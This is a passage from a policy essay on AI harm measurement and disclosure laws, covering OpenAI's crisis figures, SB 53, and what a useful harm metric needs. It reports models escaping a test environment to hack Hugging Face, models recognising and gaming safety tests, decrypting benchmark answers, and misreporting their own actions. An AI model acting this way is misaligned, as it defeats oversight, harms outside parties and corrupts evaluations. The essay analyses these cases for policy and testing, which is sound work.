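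OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly. It did not publish r or f. It also warned that later figures might not be comparable, so a second estimate might not show whether things had improved.

Even a company that counts these conversations may be unable to respond to them in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

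### Lawsuits before and after the figures

OpenAI made its improvements before it published the figures. On August 25, 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025)). The next day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The company said it was planning parental controls (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025)).

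On September 2 OpenAI announced a 120-day plan, which included sending some sensitive conversations to models that follow its safety rules more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). It introduced parental controls that month. OpenAI published the figures on October 27, when it announced changes it had already made, so publication can't have caused those changes. The lawsuit and the attorneys general plausibly sped them up. Measurement may still have helped, since OpenAI says it used its estimates to find problems and check whether the fixes worked.

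Pressure increased afterwards, but mostly because of individual cases. More families sued in November, according to Fortune (2025), and attorneys general sent another letter in December (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025). In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and a group of states began a joint investigation of the company, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

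In August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, found failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Another outside report found that warnings about teenagers at risk had not reached their parents (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

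On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence and gave dangerous medical advice, and that the company deceived people about its safety. British Columbia had sued the month before, and private plaintiffs had filed dozens of cases (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users and wanted industry-wide policies. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its social networks, so the financial risk is large.

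### The legal risk of publishing a harm rate

No other large developer seems to have published the share of its users who show these three warning signs, and OpenAI does not seem to have updated its own figures. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) instead tracks how much people use ChatGPT and for what. In response to the states' lawsuits, the company said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. That may well be true, but it doesn't measure how the chatbot responds to a teenager in crisis.

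Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason for the silence. A company that publishes a harm rate gives plaintiffs evidence that it knew about the problem, just as an employer that posts a low impact ratio in New York helps anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. In 2025 OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) and a private lawsuit, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), both quote this admission against the company.

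But there is no direct evidence that a developer has withheld a harm rate for this reason. OpenAI published its figures two months after the Raine family sued, so one prominent lawsuit did not stop it. Florida's factual allegations do not cite the percentages, though they had been public for seven months. A rate of 0.15% may be less useful in court than a transcript of a conversation with someone who died. Plaintiffs could probably make more use of the rate at which ChatGPT responded badly, which OpenAI did not publish.

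Not publishing failure rates also carries a legal risk. Florida's list of unfair practices begins with failing to warn people of ChatGPT's dangers, and the state also objects to advertising that presents the product as safe. A company that had regularly published how often its chatbot failed would have a better answer to the charge of failing to warn, but it would also have to explain why it kept selling a product that failed that often.

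## Laws that make frontier AI developers report risks and incidents

OpenAI chose to publish its figures on users in distress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, has given large AI developers less choice about reporting their most dangerous risks since it took effect in January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The law does not cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm.

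A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

### What the public sees

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover danger levels, precautions, and how the company protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders were involved.

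SB 53's preamble calls for "standardized, and objective reporting", but each developer sets its own danger thresholds and chooses its own tests. Two companies could both report that their models fall below their own thresholds, and readers couldn't tell which model was more dangerous. The disclosures the law requires therefore don't provide a harm metric like crash-test star ratings.

Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years.

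### What only the state sees

A company must publish a risk summary when it releases a model to outsiders. If only its own staff use the model, the company instead sends a confidential risk summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

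Californians can normally request government records, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must write a yearly summary of incidents for the governor and legislature that combines the figures and leaves out companies' names. Readers may learn from it whether incidents are becoming more common.

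The office has few ways to discover an incident that a company hides. Members of the public can report one, and the law protects employees who work on these risks if they go to the attorney general or federal authorities.

### A million dollars per violation

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement doesn't break either rule if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

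Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents and avoid false statements.

A fine of that size will rarely make a real safeguard cheaper than one that exists only on paper. If the real safeguard costs $5 million more, fines alone would not justify it unless a court found more than five violations, even if the attorney general were certain to catch the company. Bad publicity and private lawsuits may be stronger incentives.

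### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York passed the second such law, the RAISE Act, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says aligns directly with California's. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law based on both, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

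The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law because its threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's (Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?*). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

| | What it measures | Who measures | Who sees the results | What follows an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Catastrophic risk | The developer | The public, except for risks from internal use | Report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
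| New York | Much the same as California | The developer | The public sees the framework | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Catastrophic risk | The developer | The public sees safety protocols and risk assessments | Report to the state |
| EU code | Systemic risk, a broader category | The developer and, in most cases, outside evaluators | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

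The EU can also impose much larger fines than New York. Its maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### What companies have changed

According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law did not create them, but it probably affected their timing and content. Anthropic published a separate SB 53 compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and the Future of Life Institute noted that other developers updated theirs as the American and European deadlines approached. These are changes to documents, and there is little evidence that the law has made any particular model safer.

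A developer can also legally weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 did not prevent companies from withdrawing their pledges to pause.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation of a breach. It said that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute points to a weakness in the law. Developers write the rules that the state can fine them for breaking, so they have a reason to keep those rules vague.

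### A hack that nobody had to report

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered California's SB 53 and that OpenAI itself revealed the hack.

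OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full extent of their hacking abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
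2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The first and third require somebody to get hurt, and the second requires a disaster. The fourth is the closest to what happened, but it requires both deception and greater catastrophic risk, and a company could dispute either. The state concluded that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). If a law leaves out most near misses, officials have little to learn from until people have died. The EU code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches in which nobody is hurt, so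 the hack might have counted there.

The explanation is partly political. SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the new bill too. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier one.

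In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. An escape that stayed inside the developer's own systems would apparently still not count.

California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). In the announcement, he doesn't accuse the company of breaking SB 53, and no fines under the law are known.

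### The September pause and the governor's order

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

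This is a bigger change in conduct than anything that followed the scorecards, but no reporting law required it and no published measurement prompted it. The new escape was the immediate cause. By then OpenAI was also under investigation and faced demands for tougher rules, but outsiders can't tell how much that pressure contributed.

Newsom had acted two days before the pause. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. It told officials to study four changes to the law:

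- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' labs
- having outsiders verify the frameworks and risk reports that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would test regularly
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like the recent ones

Newsom's order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

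The resulting recommendations came out on November 18 and go further than the order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set minimum safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and use. Developers would report more kinds of incident. The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors, and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These changes would need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor will decide.

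### Verification bodies and registered auditors

California has passed two laws that could supply the outside testers. SB 813 sets up certification for independent verification organisations, which have the technical expertise to examine AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The state must publish the application criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, and under the governor's order, the preparatory work on the auditor law must be finished by December 1, 2027.

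California is the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). But neither law seems to require frontier developers to hire a verifier, since Newsom asked in his order whether the state should require this. Another new law, SB 1119, will require operators of companion chatbots to get independent child safety audits.

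Certification can exclude incompetent verifiers, but a verifier that a developer chooses and pays may still hesitate to upset its client. Audits also achieve little if officials rarely enforce the requirement, as New York City's hiring law shows. Verifiers inside the labs could do more, because they might see models that the public never uses and incidents that a company has not reported. This access would raise the chance of catching a cosmetic fix, which is low while the state relies mainly on companies' own accounts.

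### Should incident reports be public?

In SB 53, the legislature justified keeping reports secret on the grounds that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason when a report explains how a model broke through a defence that other companies still rely on. It becomes weaker once those companies have fixed the problem, so the state could publish such reports after a delay, as security researchers do with software flaws.

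Another argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. New York employers sometimes hid unflattering bias audits, and a developer that expects a report to appear in a lawsuit may interpret the definition of an incident as narrowly as it can. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. But NASA publishes individual accounts with the names removed, so anyone can study what went wrong, while California's combined summary need not contain such detail. Anonymity is also easier to preserve among thousands of pilots than among a handful of AI developers.

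*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for settled rules. Companies manage their own risks and disclose their evidence, and governments check it. The paper also says California must ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. Its argument doesn't depend on the public reading the disclosures. Bui's refinery study partly supports it, since disclosure there seems to have worked mainly through regulators. But the refinery regulators could set reduction targets. The Office of Emergency Services can review an incident report and pass it to other authorities, but SB 53 gives it no power to make a developer change a model.

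The case against secrecy is that most of the pressure described so far depends on customers, investors and rival companies hearing about incidents. The greenhouse gas evidence also suggests that managers need to see how other companies compare, which they can't do from a total that doesn't name companies.

The Hugging Face hack is a recent example of what publicity can do. Within two months, California had opened an investigation and ordered a review of its laws. Members of Congress from both parties also cited the hack when they introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). In November a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). A confidential report could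 have reached the governor and perhaps the legislature, but it would be unlikely to have led to all of these responses.

OpenAI disclosed the hack without any law forcing it to, as supporters of confidentiality can point out, but the hack had a victim outside the company that could have made it public. A developer has much less reason to announce an escape that only its own staff know about.

At the federal level, the White House has been working out safety measures with AI companies in a largely confidential process, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should be able to check evidence about AI systems instead of having to trust institutions.

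### The federal challenge

President Trump wants a light federal standard to replace the states' AI laws. His December 2025 executive order called for one, and the White House published a framework in March 2026, after two attempts in Congress to override state laws had failed (Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*). A draft House bill from a Republican and a Democrat would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

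The president's main objection is that companies would face 50 different sets of rules. According to an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, a developer also can't afford to train a separate model for each state, so one state's rules can change the product that people in other states get.

That worry is reasonable for laws that dictate how to build a model, but SB 53 mostly requires documents, so a company can train one model and send much the same report to several states. So far the states have also copied one another, and SB 53 lets California accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules if they are at least as strict. The objection is stronger against November's recommendations, because a Californian shutdown order or a cap on self-improving AI could affect users everywhere.

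OpenAI has proposed a compromise it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then override the states (Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026)). This would extend the reporting duties nationwide. It could also stop states from correcting the rules, and California found in less than a year that its definition of an incident was too narrow.

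## What an AI risk measurement needs in order to change conduct

Whether Congress or the states write the rules for frontier AI, someone will have to decide what to measure. The cases so far suggest eight features that make a published measurement more likely to change company behaviour. Most of these features are harder to achieve for AI than for cars or factories.

### Independent measurement of the product as sold

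IIHS buys its cars from dealers, so carmakers can't supply specially prepared ones. Outsiders can test an AI model in much the same way, through the service its customers use. But a developer can change a model or the filters around it overnight, so each result needs a date and the test soon needs repeating. Developers also use models internally before they sell access to them, and only the developers can see how a model behaves in private conversations.

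Some developers let outside groups test models before release but set the terms. In a 2025 comparison of eight companies, the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI had given outside testers at most three weeks of continuous access, and Google DeepMind at most five. OpenAI had the final say over which of the testers' findings went into the document it published with the model. Google DeepMind did not name its testers, and its own staff wrote the reports. The institute found no mention of outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

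Outsiders can solve part of the problem with public data. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024 through WildChat, and replaced the chatbot's last reply in each with one written by newer OpenAI models. The rates of bad behaviour in the new replies were typically within a factor of about three of the rates in real ChatGPT use. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of failure most relevant to AI agents, such as lying about having finished a task, because WildChat contains few such conversations.

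For agents and unreleased models, the best approach so far is to put independent testers inside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI behaviour (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

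OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to give such testers the same access as employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit up to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A pilot of a few weeks or months is probably closer to the bottom of that scale.

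Who funds the measurement also matters. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the leading developers would fund and that would test models they volunteer. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions it is supposed to measure. IIHS avoids this problem because insurers fund it, not carmakers.

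### Outcome validity before the worst has happened

Researchers could compare small overlap crash ratings with driver deaths in real crashes. Nobody can make a similar comparison for a test of whether a model would help with a biological weapon, unless such attacks become common enough to count.

Counts of reported incidents are a poor measure of how often AI causes harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The database relies on submitted reports, so it over-represents prominent cases and those covered in English-language news. The total also doesn't account for growth in the use of AI, so the rate of harm could have fallen while the count rose.

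A more promising approach is to check the measurement method on failures common enough to count. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They used the results to predict how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release, then compared the predictions with what happened.

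OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5 across several models. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for predictions based on the difficult prompts OpenAI normally uses.

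The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browsing tool to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Averaged over all 20 kinds of behaviour, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming it would fail as often as its predecessor. The method seems most useful when behaviour changes a lot, which is also when a warning matters most.

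Accurate predictions of ordinary failures don't prove that anyone can predict a catastrophe, but testers can check some of the steps that lead to one. Just as crash testers need data on how force injures people, a test of whether a model gives dangerous answers would be more informative with a trial of whether those answers help a novice carry out the dangerous task.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

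Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 conversations would mean 8,000 failures a week if 800 million people each had one conversation a week. Measuring a rate that low takes many trials.

If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 at that confidence takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

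Ranking two models takes more. To distinguish failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed for each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 trials per model. That many trials limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5% (z = 1.96) and gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does (z = 0.84).

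| Failure rate | Trials without a failure needed to show the true rate is lower | Trials per model needed to tell this rate from one twice as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2,350,000 |

A safety test with 1,000 prompts therefore can't reliably rank good models that fail only once or twice per 1,000 prompts. Tests often need more trials than the table suggests. Rewording one question 300,000 times doesn't give 300,000 independent trials, and if an automated grader detects only half the failures, finding none in n trials shows only that the failure rate is below 6/n.

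The cost of testing depends on what the model is doing. At one cent per conversation, 300,000 trials would cost $3,000, but at $5 per long agent task, they would cost $1.5 million. Some failures are too rare to measure this way at any reasonable price. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

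These formulas also assume that failures happen at random. An attacker searches for one prompt that works, so for deliberate misuse it makes more sense to measure how much effort that search takes.

### Tests that neither the company nor the model can anticipate

Several carmakers reinforced only the side of the car that IIHS tested, and Volkswagen wrote software to recognise an emissions test. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. During part of o3's training, before any safety training, OpenAI tested whether the model behaved as intended. The share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over that period.

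Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of records from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three American companies with closed models did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

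A model's written output doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represented test prompts and real ones differently in their internal activity.

A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, and Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

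In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct description of the test's purpose improved its results substantially and a wrong one worsened them. A model may therefore do badly because it has misidentified the test's purpose, so a published score could understate its safety as well as overstate it.

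Developers have started to report that their models recognise tests, but they say little about the effects. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that test recognition appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the audit conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the document barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

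The best way so far to keep a model from recognising a test is to build the test from real conversations. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests. Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent uses tools whose state keeps changing. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, using the original files and records, and a model that tried to distinguish the imitation from real tool use did little better than chance.

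Those conversations belong to the developer's users, so independent testers would need to run such tests inside the company or build better public collections. They could also run each test with and without hints of its purpose and publish the difference in results. To stop the company itself from preparing for a test, they can keep the questions secret and choose them at random, as IIHS considered choosing at random which side of a car to test.

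### One comparable result, on which some products already do well

After the Volvo S40 earned four stars, other carmakers could no longer say that no car could do so. FAR.AI's ranking of AI safeguards works similarly, because it puts a dollar figure on breaking each model's safeguards and two of the four models withstood every attack. Breaking the safeguards of the weakest model, Grok 4.5, cost $58 across all the fields tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also sets out a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that other developers already use, so a company can hardly call it unachievable.

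A good score may only mean that the tester didn't try very hard. In FAR.AI's tests, expertise increased the number of working attacks on some models about tenfold. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "good" or "very good" on AILuminate in normal use, but every model did worse when testers tried to get round its safeguards.

Giving every model the same test doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could be little better than guessing on another. They therefore put equal effort into each model, using a fifth of the records to find the questions that worked best on it. A published ranking could also equalise effort across models and state the budget beside each result, for example that testers found nothing with $1,000 and public tools but succeeded with $10,000 and an expert.

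Testers also need a common definition of failure, but developers disagree about what a model should refuse to do. When Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies, they used an OpenAI model to judge which replies were misaligned, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured its own company's models. An outside body with published definitions would be more credible, especially to the companies that ranked last.

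### Renewal as models reach the top score

Crash ratings had much less influence on carmakers once nearly every car did well. AI models improve much faster than cars, so tests of them can lose their value sooner. A test can also lose its value if the answers get out. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the public benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Answers to such benchmarks also leak through academic papers and blog posts.

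Testers can replace the questions on a schedule announced in advance, much as Euro NCAP updates its requirements. An AI test would probably need new questions several times a year. But frequent changes make it hard to tell whether models have improved, as happened when the transparency index rewrote most of its indicators in 2025. To keep scores comparable, testers can run the old and new versions once on the same models. If the models average 90 on the old version and 70 on the new one, a later score of 75 on the new version is an improvement, even though it is lower than 90.

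Some measures stay useful longer than others. An attack price has no maximum, so it can keep rising as safeguards improve, provided the testers keep up with new attacks. Tests built from recent conversations also stay current, because people keep finding new uses for AI.

### An audience able to impose a cost

Volkswagen's long resistance ended when California threatened to refuse approval for its next cars. Most chatbot users have no comparable power, but business buyers, insurers, public purchasers and regulators might.

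Business buyers may already have some influence, since the developers that sell mainly to them disclose more. Insurers could also base premiums on a model's failure rate. Suppose a company's chatbot has a million conversations a year and each serious failure costs $50,000. With a model that fails in 1 in 100,000 conversations, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. With one that fails in 2 in 100,000, it is $1 million. An insurer that trusted those figures could charge $500,000 less if the company used the safer model, which would give the company a strong reason to switch and the developer of the other model a reason to improve it.

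Distinguishing those two rates by testing would take over two million conversations per model. Insurance claims could distinguish them with less effort. An insurer with 100 such customers would expect about 1,000 serious failures a year from one model and 2,000 from the other. If insurers agreed to pool and publish their claims records, those records would also be a harm metric.

Insurance works less well for very large losses. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays out roughly $100 million every year and can plan for it. If the customers all use the same model and a flaw in it would hit them all at once, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. A catastrophe could also cost more than the insurer or the developer could pay, and most of the victims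 would not be customers. Insurers are therefore better placed to reduce frequent, moderate harms than the disasters SB 53 is about.

Public purchasers don't need a full ranking, because they can refuse to buy a model that falls below a minimum. FAR.AI suggests using its standard this way. This would put pressure on developers that want government contracts, but others could ignore it.

A regulator that can refuse approval has the most direct power, because a company can't sell its product until it complies. SB 53 doesn't give California this power over AI models. According to Tech Policy Press, a federal executive order provides for a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Officials can act on classified results, but buyers, insurers and rival developers can't.

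### Coverage that companies cannot opt out of

In New York, each employer decides for itself whether the bias audit law covers its software, and researchers found audits from only 5% of the employers they checked. KLD, by contrast, rated companies without asking them. AI testers can do the same with any model the public can use or download, although a hostile company may try to block them.

Testing unreleased models still depends on the developer's consent. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord includes independent audits, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation. The labs have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with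 control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

All six signatories are American. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral are not among them, so attackers could still turn to those companies' open-weight models.

A law could cover every developer that sells in a country and exceeds a threshold outsiders can check, such as revenue. California's SB 813 will certify verifiers, but it doesn't seem to require developers to hire them. The test for downloadable models has to come before release, because the developer can't recall the copies.

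### Penalties for false or missing figures

Volkswagen's deception cost it more than €32 billion, while American factories that estimated their toxic releases carelessly risked little, because nobody audited the figures. In the earlier model, if a real safeguard costs $50 million more than a cosmetic one and the chance of getting caught is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $250 million to make the real one cheaper. SB 53's fines are far below that. Fines set as a percentage of revenue, like the EU's, are more likely to keep up with the size of these companies.

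A missing figure should hurt a company at least as much as a bad one, or companies with bad figures won't publish them. The easiest way to arrange this is to give the lowest grade to any model without a result. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a similar feature. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to Mowshowitz.

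Companies also need some protection when they honestly report bad figures. Lawmakers could provide that a legally required figure is not, on its own, proof of fault in a lawsuit. Companies would then have less reason to withhold bad figures, but people harmed by the product would lose some evidence, so the protection would be best limited to figures that an independent body has checked.

### How publishing a result could backfire

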